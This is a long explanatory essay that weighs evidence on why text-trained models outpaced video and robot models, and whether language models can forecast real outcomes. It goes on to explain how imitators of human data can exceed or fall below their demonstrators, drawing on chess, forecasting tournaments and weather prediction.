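Networks that predict pixels have also proved more capable than the bouncing balls suggest. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, without training it for the task. They tried 62 tasks informally, from showing how to roll a burrito to predicting whether things float, and measured seven others more carefully. In one of these, a red circle had to move through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. With ten attempts at each 5×5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of them, while Veo 2, announced about five months earlier, solved 14%. Specialised systems still did better on standard tasks such as finding the edges of objects.

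It is hard to know how much of this ability came from video. A language model rewrote the instructions before Veo 3 received them, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the sudoku puzzles. But they found that a language model on its own, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises a related problem. If a prompt describes an apple falling and the apple in the video falls, the generator may have modelled gravity or may only have followed the prompt.

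The mazes also allow a small test of digestion, because Gemini received them both as pictures and as text. In the text version, characters marked the walls and paths, so someone had already reduced the picture to the parts that mattered. Gemini beat Veo 3 on small mazes when given text, but generally struggled when given pictures. On 9×9 mazes, it fell behind Veo 3 even with text. The text made the mazes easier to read, but the larger ones still required a long search for a path, and drawing the route frame by frame may have helped Veo 3 with that.

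Some robot developers now start from video generators instead of models that describe pictures. DreamZero, the system in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, predicts a robot's movements and the video that should result from them. Larger video generators made better predictions, and the robot then acted more successfully. After training on one type of robot, DreamZero adapted to another with only 30 minutes of data. *Action Images* (2026) draws the movements into the video itself, so the generator can control a robot arm without a separate network for actions. DreamZero takes its instructions in words, but its knowledge of how things move comes largely from video.

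### Other reasons text could have come first

Text may simply carry more information per token than video does. An hour of narration at 160 words a minute comes to about 10,000 tokens. When Tong and colleagues trained on raw pixels, they divided each frame into 256 patches, so an hour of video at one frame per second would come to about 920,000 patches. This explanation is hard to separate from Levine's, because text is dense partly because people leave things out. One test would be to compare visual features of the same size, some learned from captions and some from images alone. If only density matters, both kinds should work equally well. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, both beat features meant for reconstructing the picture. SigLIP 2, which learned from captions, did best, but the networks that produced the features also differed in other ways.

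Text and video are both abundant online, as Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, so a shortage of video is not a good explanation for why text models came first. But vision may need more data to reach the same standard. Tong and colleagues estimated that the best amount of training data grows with computation C as C^0.63 for vision and C^0.53 for language. By their calculation, going from a network with a billion parameters to one with a trillion multiplies the ideal ratio of visual data to text by 51. This is a long extrapolation from small networks, and a different network design halved the difference between the exponents. If the gap between text and video models closes as developers spend more on video, then the main obstacle to learning from undigested data was cost.

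For robots, a more serious rival explanation is the lack of recorded actions. A written sentence is a complete record of what the writer did, word by word, and a language model produces the same kind of output. A video of someone pouring tea shows what happens to the cup but not the signals that went to the muscles. This would explain why a small amount of robot data helps so much once a network has learned from video, as with V-JEPA 2's 62 hours and DreamZero's 30 minutes. The lack of recorded actions can't be the whole explanation, because V-JEPA 2 grasped the box in only a quarter of its attempts across both laboratories. Recorded actions are also becoming less scarce. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a robot model called Xiaomi-Robotics-1, whose developers claim to have used over 100,000 hours of real robot recordings. An experiment could separate the explanations by giving the same action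 data to three networks: one that had learned from captioned pictures, one from video alone, and one with no earlier training.

We also judge intelligence largely by asking questions in words, which favours systems that learned from words. V-JEPA 2 could answer questions about videos only after its developers connected it to a language model. Scores for video generators can also depend heavily on the wording of the request. When Wiedemer and colleagues asked Veo 3 to complete symmetrical patterns, its success rate on random patterns differed by 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompts. Text models would do much worse on a wordless test in which a system has to make a table match a photograph. But this explains little about household robots, since a robot that drops the plates has failed whichever test we use.

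None of these experiments gave text and video models equal computation and then tested both without words, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from digestion. Digestion probably explains much of why text models worked first, because writers had already made the data compact and grouped similar cases together. It explains less of why robot models came later, since they also lack recorded actions and need precise control. It explains very little about the bouncing-ball experiment, where there was nothing irrelevant to remove.

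### Predicting the weather without words

Weather forecasting is the clearest case of a network learning to predict part of the world without human prose. Google DeepMind's GenCast learned from about four decades of atmospheric records. It predicts the state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead from its state now and 12 hours ago, then repeats the process to forecast up to 15 days. It can produce many different forecasts from the same start, and uses them to estimate the chance of each outcome. Its developers reported in 2024 that it was more accurate on most measures than the leading European system, which runs a physical simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions.

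People had still prepared GenCast's training data. Meteorologists had decided which quantities to record, such as temperature, pressure, wind and humidity, and a physical simulation had filled the gaps between measurements. Like writers, these scientists had processed the world before a model learned from it, but they had done so with instruments and equations. GenCast therefore fits the broad idea that human abstractions make the world easier to learn, but is evidence against the narrower idea that they have to come from text.

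Weather also has the advantage that the same physical laws apply everywhere, so every part of every map is another example of them. The records contain most of what determines the next few days' weather, just as the full diary contained all 20 readings. Video of a street contains much less of what determines pedestrians' actions, because it doesn't show where they intend to go. Text can supply some of that information, since people often write about their plans.

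## Whether language models can predict events and experiments, or only what people would say

GenCast learned to predict the weather from weather records, whereas language models learn mostly from what people have written. Sutton told Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Researchers can test this claim by asking models about experiments and events whose outcomes the models could not have read about.

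### What a fair test needs

A model that correctly names the winner of last year's election may have memorised the result from its training text. To rule this out, the outcome must be unknown when developers collect that text, and any search tool the model uses must be unable to find it. The second condition is hard to guarantee when researchers save time by testing a system on past questions, because a search can turn up pages that reveal the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test of this kind in which a system narrowly beat the median superforecaster (superforecasters are people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts). The system's developers found that leaks affected 1.65% of its search results, a small proportion that might still matter when the lead is so narrow.

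People also have to answer the same questions for comparison, since 70% accuracy is impressive on some sets of questions and poor on others. Only the success of a base model working from memory would be direct evidence of what a model learns from next-token prediction. Some other systems are trained further on the results of earlier experiments, or combine the forecasts of several models that are given news articles.

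### Neuroscience abstracts

BrainBench, introduced in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), takes abstracts from recent issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience* and pairs each with an altered version that reports a different finding. Neuroscientists read both versions and choose the one they think is real. For models, the researchers calculate each version's perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average log loss in bits per token, and count the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. This is an unusually direct test of next-token prediction because the models aren't asked to choose. In an example from *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), the two versions have perplexities of 1.459 and 2.173, or about 0.54 and 1.12 bits per token.

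The models chose the true finding more often than the neuroscientists did, and a model with further training on neuroscience papers did better still. The models were also more likely to be right when they were more confident.

But an abstract contains clues to its result. Researchers write the opening sentences after they know what they found, and they probably choose background that leads up to it. A model could use these clues without knowing much about brains. The neuroscientists saw the same sentences, so the clues don't make the comparison unfair, but they make it harder to tell whether the models were better at neuroscience or at picking up clues from how neuroscientists write.

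*Beyond Human-Like Processing* reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well. This is less surprising given that a perfect predictor would assign a text the same total probability in either direction. But a model that reads the finding before the method can't be following the experiment from cause to effect.

### Experiments on people

Sutton's distinction between predicting what will happen and predicting what people would say nearly disappears in a survey experiment, because the outcome is what people say. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of social science experiments. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4 correctly predicted the direction and relative size of effects across a wide range of studies, often more reliably than human experts. Some of the studies were unpublished, so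 GPT-4 is much less likely to have memorised their results.

Training on real responses improves these predictions. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. After training on some of the experiments, a model with 14 billion parameters predicted the spread of responses in the others 26% better than before and 13% better than GPT-4o.

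Field experiments are a harder test, because they measure what people do. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 of them. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of this accuracy may come from memorised results. The system was least accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. People often say one thing and do another on these subjects, so a system that had learned mainly what people say would predict their behaviour poorly. Another possible explanation is that post-training makes a model less likely to predict that people will behave badly.

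### Results in machine learning

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict the results of AI research. Each question describes two ideas, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asks which did better on most of a set of benchmarks. At least one idea in each of the 1,585 pairs came out after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024. The models could search only for papers published before that date.

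GPT-4.1 got 51.9% of the pairs right, which Wen and colleagues regard as no better than guessing. But they asked about every pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and counted the answer as wrong if the two replies disagreed. Guessing independently each time would score only 25%.

Further training on the results of 6,000 older pairs raised GPT-4.1's score to 77%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 45% to 54%, which suggests that the descriptions contain no easy clue to the winner. The trained model's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, so it was probably not relying on the fact that researchers rarely publish new methods that lose to old ones. Its accuracy also held up when the researchers attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas.

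Twenty-five researchers in language processing also judged 45 of the pairs, five to a pair. Their majority vote was right on 22, and the trained system was right on 29. Even a panel of the best person on each topic, chosen after the scores were known, got only 27. The sample is small, and someone guessing at random would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time. The system also scored 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas, where it could not have found the results anywhere.

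GPT-4.1 did well only after training on thousands of outcomes, so its 77% doesn't measure what it learned from predicting text. But 6,000 comparisons are very few to learn a research field from, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gained little from them. GPT-4.1 probably already had much of the relevant knowledge and learned from the training how to apply it. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly found that small models trained on past results could match or beat leading models that hadn't been, although it covered only language processing.

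### Forecasting the news

ForecastBench uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so models cannot have memorised the answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched it, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model. A later update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported Brier scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better.

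In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish the best systems from superforecasters. The leading system, from the start-up Cassi, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Half the benchmark's questions concern data series such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on the market questions.

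The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered later questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment (2026) objects to comparing improving systems with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasts, but the institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

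The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. It hides the predictions of its professional forecasters, the Pros, so the bots can't copy them. The table shows the bot team's average score against the Pro team, where zero would mean they did equally well (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

| Season | Bot team's score |
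|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). However, four of the ten Pros beat every bot.

Bots have also done well against the general public. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours. Other bots came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. The people who enter are not necessarily the best forecasters. The scoring also rewards whoever is close to the right answer for longest, which may favour a program that can update its forecasts day and night.

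Nearly all these systems read the news before they forecast. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, attributes their success mainly to research. It gives the example of Preseen's own bot, which read Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. The forecaster thinks bots still have worse judgement than people, but can make up for it by working out how often similar things have happened before. If so, the tournaments show that a language model can draw sound conclusions from records of events, but they show much less about how well it could predict those events from training alone.

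### Averaged opinion or knowledge of the world

A system could match superforecasters using only what people already know. An average of many people's forecasts usually beats most individual forecasts, so a system could do well just by averaging opinions. We have to compare its forecasts with the consensus available to it to find out whether they are any better.

Suppose a market puts an event at 60% and a system says 80%. If the event happens, the system's Brier score is 0.04 and the market's is 0.16, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the system scores 0.64 and the market 0.36. The system therefore does better on average only if the true chance is above 70%. A system that repeatedly scores better than the market has information the market lacks, or makes better use of the same information.

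ForecastBench shows participants each market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so their scores can be compared with the score for copying that price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that anyone who submitted the price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on the benchmark's index in August 2026. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6.

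Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. This is a somewhat harsh standard, since participants hadn't seen that price. Most sets (442) were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi came closest, and both would have counted as significantly more accurate if Dominus had tested only them, so the best system may improve on the market consensus.

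The benchmark's own baseline models, which lack search tools, typically scored 51.5 on market questions when they weren't given the market price. That is barely above the 50 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. With the price they scored 68.1, which is still worse than copying the price.

Wen and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of knowledge beyond expert opinion. The experts' majority vote was wrong on more than half of the 45 pairs. The trained system got seven more pairs right than the majority did, so it must have been right on at least seven that the majority got wrong. Wen and colleagues also picked out pairs in which the idea with more complicated mathematics had failed. People often wrongly favoured the more complicated idea in these pairs, but the system did not. It had learned from the results of earlier experiments, which may be how it avoided the experts'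 bias.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, people and AI systems have also made the same mistake, underestimating progress in AI every year. In summer 2026, for example, both put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year at only 5%, which the essay counts as a failure. We would expect such errors from systems that had absorbed human forecasters' habits, such as assuming that the future will resemble the past. But the errors all concern one subject, and a system that reasoned independently from the same history might have made them too.

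Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that telling an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't help. The forecaster gives higher numbers on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply. It seems to copy the conclusions of people who hold this view rather than their reasoning.

### What is left of Sutton's claim

Sutton's statement that language models can't predict what will happen is false as worded. They have predicted the results of unpublished experiments, and with search tools they forecast events about as well as the best people. Even copying market prices would be a way of predicting events, because those prices are fairly accurate.

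The claim that language models predict only what people would say is harder to dismiss when it is limited to the effects of actions. In the interview with Patel, Sutton described knowledge as about what will happen "if you do some action", which a learner can check against its own experience. Questions in forecasting tournaments are mostly about events that the forecaster doesn't influence. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute's researchers tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The systems have improved since, but the researchers think they are still behind the top superforecasters.

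Even a good conditional forecast may not predict the effect of an action. A party may win an election because the economy is already bad, so its victory can predict a bad economy without causing one. The researchers are using the strategy game Freeciv to separate prediction from causation, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

In *Automated Social Science* (2024), language models played the participants in simulated social experiments. When researchers asked a model to predict the results, it predicted effects that were, on average, 13.2 times larger than those in the simulations. The models could produce the behaviour, but the size of this error is a reason for caution about using a model's predictions in place of an experiment.

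*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tests something closer to what Sutton had in mind. Models had to predict which changes to the training or running of AI systems would work best. The test drew on more than 2,600 experimental records from nine research settings. Giving models knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true rankings by 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. This could help more than switching to another model or having the model reason for longer.

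When models used their predictions to choose which experiments to run over several rounds, experience from the same setting increased the best improvement they found by 15.8%, and experience from other settings increased it by 11.6%. So Sutton is right that a model benefits from seeing the consequences of actions in the setting where it has to act, but much of what it learns from those consequences also applies in other settings.

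## Whether an imitator is limited to the level of the people it imitates

Most of the systems that forecast as well as the best people could search the web, and many had learned from past results, so they don't show how far imitation alone can go. One argument holds that it can't go far beyond human level. A base model learns to explain physics or write recipes by reproducing what people write about physics and cooking. Better prediction brings its output closer to what people write, so its progress should slow somewhere near the level of the best people. This is a reason to doubt, for base models, the common view that nothing is special about human ability and that a system improving quickly as it approaches our level will probably keep improving quickly beyond it.

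The argument applies only to abilities that a model takes from its training text. A network might still become far better than we are at picking up patterns in language, or do human-level work much faster. Developers can also build on imitation, for example with a program that calls a model many times and combines its answers.

Training keeps rewarding better prediction even after a model predicts text better than people can. But sampling from a perfect predictor of a weather forecaster's bulletins would produce forecasts exactly as good as the forecaster's own. To do better, an imitator would have to benefit from copying many people at once, or from a sampling method that favours their better work.

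### Four meanings of "superhuman"

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) distinguishes four standards an imitator might meet. Suppose a coastal town and an inland town will both reach 10 degrees tomorrow. A coastal forecaster predicts 11 for the coastal town and 15 for the inland town, while an inland forecaster predicts 5 and 9. In the table, a is the right answer, âᵢ is person i's answer, m is the number of people, and E is an average over questions.

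| Standard | The imitator must do at least as well as | Error to match | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | People on average | (1/m) Σ E[(a − âᵢ)²] | 13 |
| Medium | The average of everyone's answers | E[(a − (1/m) Σ âᵢ)²] | 4 |
| Strong | The best single person | minᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²] | 13 |
| Super-strong | The best person on each question | E[minᵢ (a − âᵢ)²] | 1 |

An imitator that gives the average answers, 8 and 12, has an error of 4. It meets the first three standards but not the fourth. The medium standard is harder than the strong one here, but it can also be easier. If the coastal forecaster had been exactly right about both towns, averaging in the other forecaster's mistakes could not have improved the answers.

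Cunningham thinks that imitation can easily meet the first three standards and that the interesting question is whether it can meet the fourth.

### How copying many people can help

Cunningham describes five mechanisms by which an imitator could surpass the people it imitates. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three, which largely overlap with his. It defines a model as "transcending" its demonstrators if it outperforms every one of them, which is Cunningham's strong standard.

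Cunningham's first mechanism is noise, and Abreu and colleagues call the corresponding process denoising. People disagree, and the same person may answer differently on different days. A program that always gives the average answer avoids this variation.

Specialisation, or selection in the taxonomy, can make an imitator more accurate than the people it imitates, because people tend to write about what they know. A question about beetles usually gets an answer from someone who knows about beetles, so a program that predicts the usual answer will sound like an entomologist. If a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, each will be right 60% of the time over an equal mix of questions. If each writes 80% of the answers in their own field, a program that copies the answers in proportion will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%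 of the time. This falls to 60% if each writes half the answers in both fields.

Abreu and colleagues state a general condition for two experts. An imitator that follows its learned probabilities can beat both of them only if the average over questions of

(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)

is positive. Here r is how well each expert does on a question, and g is the share of the answers that each one writes. In other words, experts must tend to write more about the questions on which they do better.

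People don't always write about what they know best. Cunningham points out that the people who write most about astrology aren't a reliable source on personality, and that GPT-4 listed the traits of Virgos as though they were facts. In his model, if everyone wrote about everything, an imitator would learn the average opinion and do worse than specialists on their own subjects.

His third mechanism is interpolation, which corresponds to generalisation in the taxonomy. His example is algebraic, but two farmers can illustrate the same point. Both know that a field with irrigation and fertiliser yields 10 tonnes. One has also seen a yield of 6 tonnes without irrigation, and the other a yield of 7 tonnes without fertiliser. If the two effects add together, a field with neither will yield 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 tonnes. Neither farmer has enough information to work this out, but a program trained on both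 their records does. Anyone who reads both records does too, so the program has surpassed the writers but not necessarily a well-informed reader.

The fourth mechanism is better priors, meaning better assumptions about what patterns to expect. Suppose astronomical records contain a cycle that no astronomer has noticed, and a network learns it. If someone asks the network where Venus will be on 16 June, it should give an astronomer's answer, without the cycle, because the answer is judgement text. If the prompt is the start of a record of where astronomers saw Venus on 16 June, the network should use the cycle, because the record is outcome text. Cunningham presents this as a hypothetical case and knew of no clear example in a language model. The nearest evidence comes from research since the 1950s, which has found that simple regression formulas can make some clinical judgements from a few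 measurements better than experts can.

The fifth mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people use but can't state. Many people can recognise a persuasive advert but couldn't write one. A program that has learned to predict their reactions could search through possible adverts for the one they would find most persuasive. That search isn't pure imitation, because it goes beyond matching what people write.

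The taxonomy has no separate category for priors, although generalisation depends on them. A network can combine facts from different experts only if it tends to learn simple rules for combining them instead of memorising every case. The taxonomy does not cover tacit knowledge.

### Voting and sampling temperature

Suppose 11 judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, which happens about 92% of the time. If all 11 make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Voting can also lower accuracy. If each judge is right 40% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

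An imitator trained on these judges' answers can give the majority's answer without being designed to. If eight of the 11 judges would say "yes" to a question, a perfect imitator gives "yes" a probability of 8/11. At a sampling temperature of one, it answers as a randomly chosen judge would, so it is right 70% of the time. At a temperature close to zero, it nearly always gives the majority's answer, so it is right about 92% of the time.

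Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a general version of this. They assume that each of k experts is equally likely to answer any given question, and that the imitator learns their combined probabilities perfectly. At a temperature of one, its average score is

R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k,

where Rᵢ is the average score of expert i. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the imitator can't beat the best expert. This is an exact version of the ceiling argument. It doesn't apply to the lawyer and the doctor when they write mostly about their own fields, because they are then not equally likely to answer each question.

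"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" proves that sampling at a low temperature lets an imitator beat every expert if and only if always choosing the most likely answer would do so. Even a single demonstrator can be enough. Suppose a chess player with ten legal moves plays the best one 70% of the time and picks at random from all ten the other 30%. The best move then has a probability of 73%, and each of the others has 3%. An imitator at a very low temperature will play the best move almost every time. But real players' mistakes are rarely random. If most players fall for the same trap, the most likely move is the mistake, and a low temperature makes the imitator choose it more often.

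### Experiments with invented facts

Abreu and colleagues tested the three processes in the taxonomy by training language models on text from simulated experts. They took a real database of facts about people, places and organisations and replaced the names with invented ones, so no model could have seen the facts before. Each expert knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about others. A program turned each expert's beliefs into short paragraphs, and the researchers trained models on all the paragraphs together.

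In the denoising experiment, every expert held a different random set of false beliefs. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model that always chose its most likely answer got more than 80% right. The most common answer was usually correct because the 20 experts who knew a typical fact all gave the same answer, while the other 80 spread theirs over many wrong ones. When it sampled its answers at a temperature of one, the model did about as well as a single expert.

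To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave experts different specialities. Accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and each wrote mostly about what they knew, even in a test where each expert knew only 1% of the facts. It fell as the experts wrote more about other subjects.

The generalisation experiment was harder because the model had to combine facts known to different experts. One expert might know which town a poet was born in, and another might know who founded the town, but neither could say who founded the poet's birthplace. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on true single facts and up to 80,000 two-step facts, each of which some expert knew in full. They then tested it on two-step facts that no expert knew. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut such as giving the most common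 answer of the right type. It had learned the single facts almost perfectly, so its difficulty was in combining them.

Writing the single facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37%. Chain of thought raised it to over 60%, because the model could first write the name of the town and then recall who founded it. Each step used a fact that some expert knew, so chain of thought turned a problem of generalisation into two problems of selection.

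These experiments support the theory but don't show how often its conditions hold in ordinary text. Programs generated the experts, making their errors independent in one experiment and matching their writing to their expertise in another. Real people read the same newspapers and pick up the same misconceptions, and they also write about subjects they don't understand.

### Predicting a player and beating one

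Chess allows a better test with real people, because millions of players have complete records of their moves and accurate skill ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained nine networks, called Maia, to predict moves on the chess site Lichess. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in a narrow rating range, and the nine ranges ran from about 1100 to about 1900.

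Each Maia was most accurate for players rated close to the ones it had learned from, and correctly predicted between 50.8% and 52.9% of their moves. The chess engine Stockfish matched people's moves 33% to 41% of the time, depending on how far ahead it searched. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. Making Stockfish search less deeply weakened its play without making it more humanlike, and the deepest search tended to give the best predictions even for fairly weak players.

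Maia also predicted serious blunders better than Leela, as would be expected of an imitator that has learned people's characteristic mistakes. Letting Maia look ahead at possible continuations cut its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The researchers note that 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength. Maia learned to model ordinary players better from the same number of human games, so the amount of data can't explain why it didn't become a champion.

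Later systems have predicted human moves more accurately. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) used one network for all skill levels, taking both players' ratings as input. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, which treats the moves of a game like the words of a text. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, the newest of these systems. The table shows the percentage of human moves each system predicted in two sets of test games, one made by Maia-2's developers and the other by Allie's.

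| System | Maia-2 test games | Allie test games |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, deepest search tested | 40.4% | – |
| Leela, most accurate version tested | 44.5% | – |
| Maia | 51.4% | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 53.7% |
| Allie, with search | – | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | – | 57.1% |

As far as researchers know, OpenAI never specifically trained GPT-3.5 to play chess, yet it predicted people's moves better than Maia-2, a system built for that purpose.

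No system can predict close to 100% of human moves because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, an amateur who reaches the same position twice won't always make the same move. But some of the remaining error comes from missing information. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports that a network that was also given the players' clock times predicted 1.34 percentage points more moves than Maia-3. The gap was 4.92 points when players were about to run out of time, and most of it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the clock times.

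An imitator's match rate doesn't measure how well it plays. The Maia trained on players rated around 1100 had a rating of 1487 in fast games on Lichess, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). Maia plays the move it predicts is most likely, so it leaves out blunders that each of those players makes only occasionally. The researchers also removed moves from the test games when the player had less than 30 seconds left, and they prepared the training games similarly, so Maia may have trained on few of the worst moves people make in a hurry.

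### Outplaying the training games

Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this effect of low temperature. They trained three networks, each with 50 million parameters, on Lichess games from 2023, using only players rated up to 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The networks received each game as a string of characters recording the moves and the result, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate each network, the researchers had it play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. It lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five attempts.

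At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks reached ratings of around 1500, so the first was rated nearly 500 points higher than any player it had learned from. The networks outperformed the players they imitated only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate the first network's chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player may play reasonably for 20 moves and then lose the queen. At low temperature, the network avoids many such mistakes because other weak players in the same position would have made different ones.

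The third network didn't play better than its best demonstrators. Edwin Zhang and colleagues think this is because its training games contained less variety. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' choices varied most in the games with the 1000 limit and least in those with the 1500 limit. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Better players make fewer random mistakes for the network to average away, and they may share their remaining weaknesses.

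This is plausible, but three networks are not much evidence. The first two levelled off at about the rating that the third did not exceed. A network this small, which has to follow the game without a board, may be unable to play much better than 1500, whoever it learns from. Training it on moves by a much stronger player would help to tell these explanations apart.

Allie shows that human games contain enough information to support much stronger play. Besides predicting moves, it learned from the results of 91 million human games to estimate who would win from any position. A search program used both predictions to compare possible continuations, and searched more in positions where Allie predicted a person would think longer. Maia and four versions of Allie played a total of 7,483 games against people on Lichess. The version with this search differed in strength from its opponents by an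 average of only 49 rating points. It was about as strong as opponents rated 2500, a level that fewer than 1 in 200 Lichess players reach.

Versions of Allie without search or with a fixed amount of search matched their opponents' strength much less well. Strong players calculate many moves ahead, and an imitator may not be able to reproduce the result of that calculation in one forward pass. Search adds the missing computation, but it also means that the version with variable search was no longer a pure imitator. That version matched very strong players but was not shown to surpass the best of them.

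The type of network doesn't cause the limit. Monroe and colleagues used the design behind Maia-3 to train a larger network on games that Leela had played against itself. Choosing each move in a single pass, without search, it solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Adding it to the full Leela engine helped Leela beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. This network was also an imitator, but it imitated Leela, which was already far better than any person.

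### Falling below the demonstrator

An imitator can also do worse than the people it copies. Someone who learns to drive only by watching a careful driver never sees how to recover from a skid. A small steering error may put the learner in a situation the careful driver never faced, where another error is more likely.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose an imitator has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step as long as it stays in situations the demonstrator would encounter, and the task lasts T steps. In the worst case, after its first mistake it gets every later step wrong as well. A mistake at the first step then costs T steps, one at the second costs T − 1, and so on, which gives an expected total of roughly

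ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2.

If an imitator has a probability ε = 0.001 of making a first mistake at each of T = 100 steps, and never recovers from it, it makes about 5 mistakes on average. If it recovered immediately, it would average only 0.1. Ross and Bagnell proved that the average number of extra mistakes is at most εT², so doubling the length of a task can quadruple them. In later work with Geoffrey Gordon, they reduced the problem by letting the imitator act and asking the demonstrator what to do in the situations it reached.

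LeCun has used a similar argument against language models. During training, a model continues text that people wrote, but when it generates an answer, it continues its own text. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens is still acceptable is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

For e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 37%. A model analysing a chess game might write that White has captured the queen when the queen is still on the board. If it treats the mistake as true, the rest of the analysis will be wrong. Chess books seldom contain this kind of mistake, so the model has had little training in continuing from one.

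The formula assumes that an error on any token is equally harmful and that a model never recovers. Neither assumption is very plausible. People correct themselves in writing, so a model can learn to do the same. Many tokens also make little difference to whether an answer is right. In the measurement described earlier, Fang and colleagues classed 9% of tokens as key. If only that share mattered, the same error rate on those tokens would leave 91% of 1,000-token answers acceptable. Longer text can also reduce mistakes, as it did when Abreu and colleagues' model wrote out the intermediate step.

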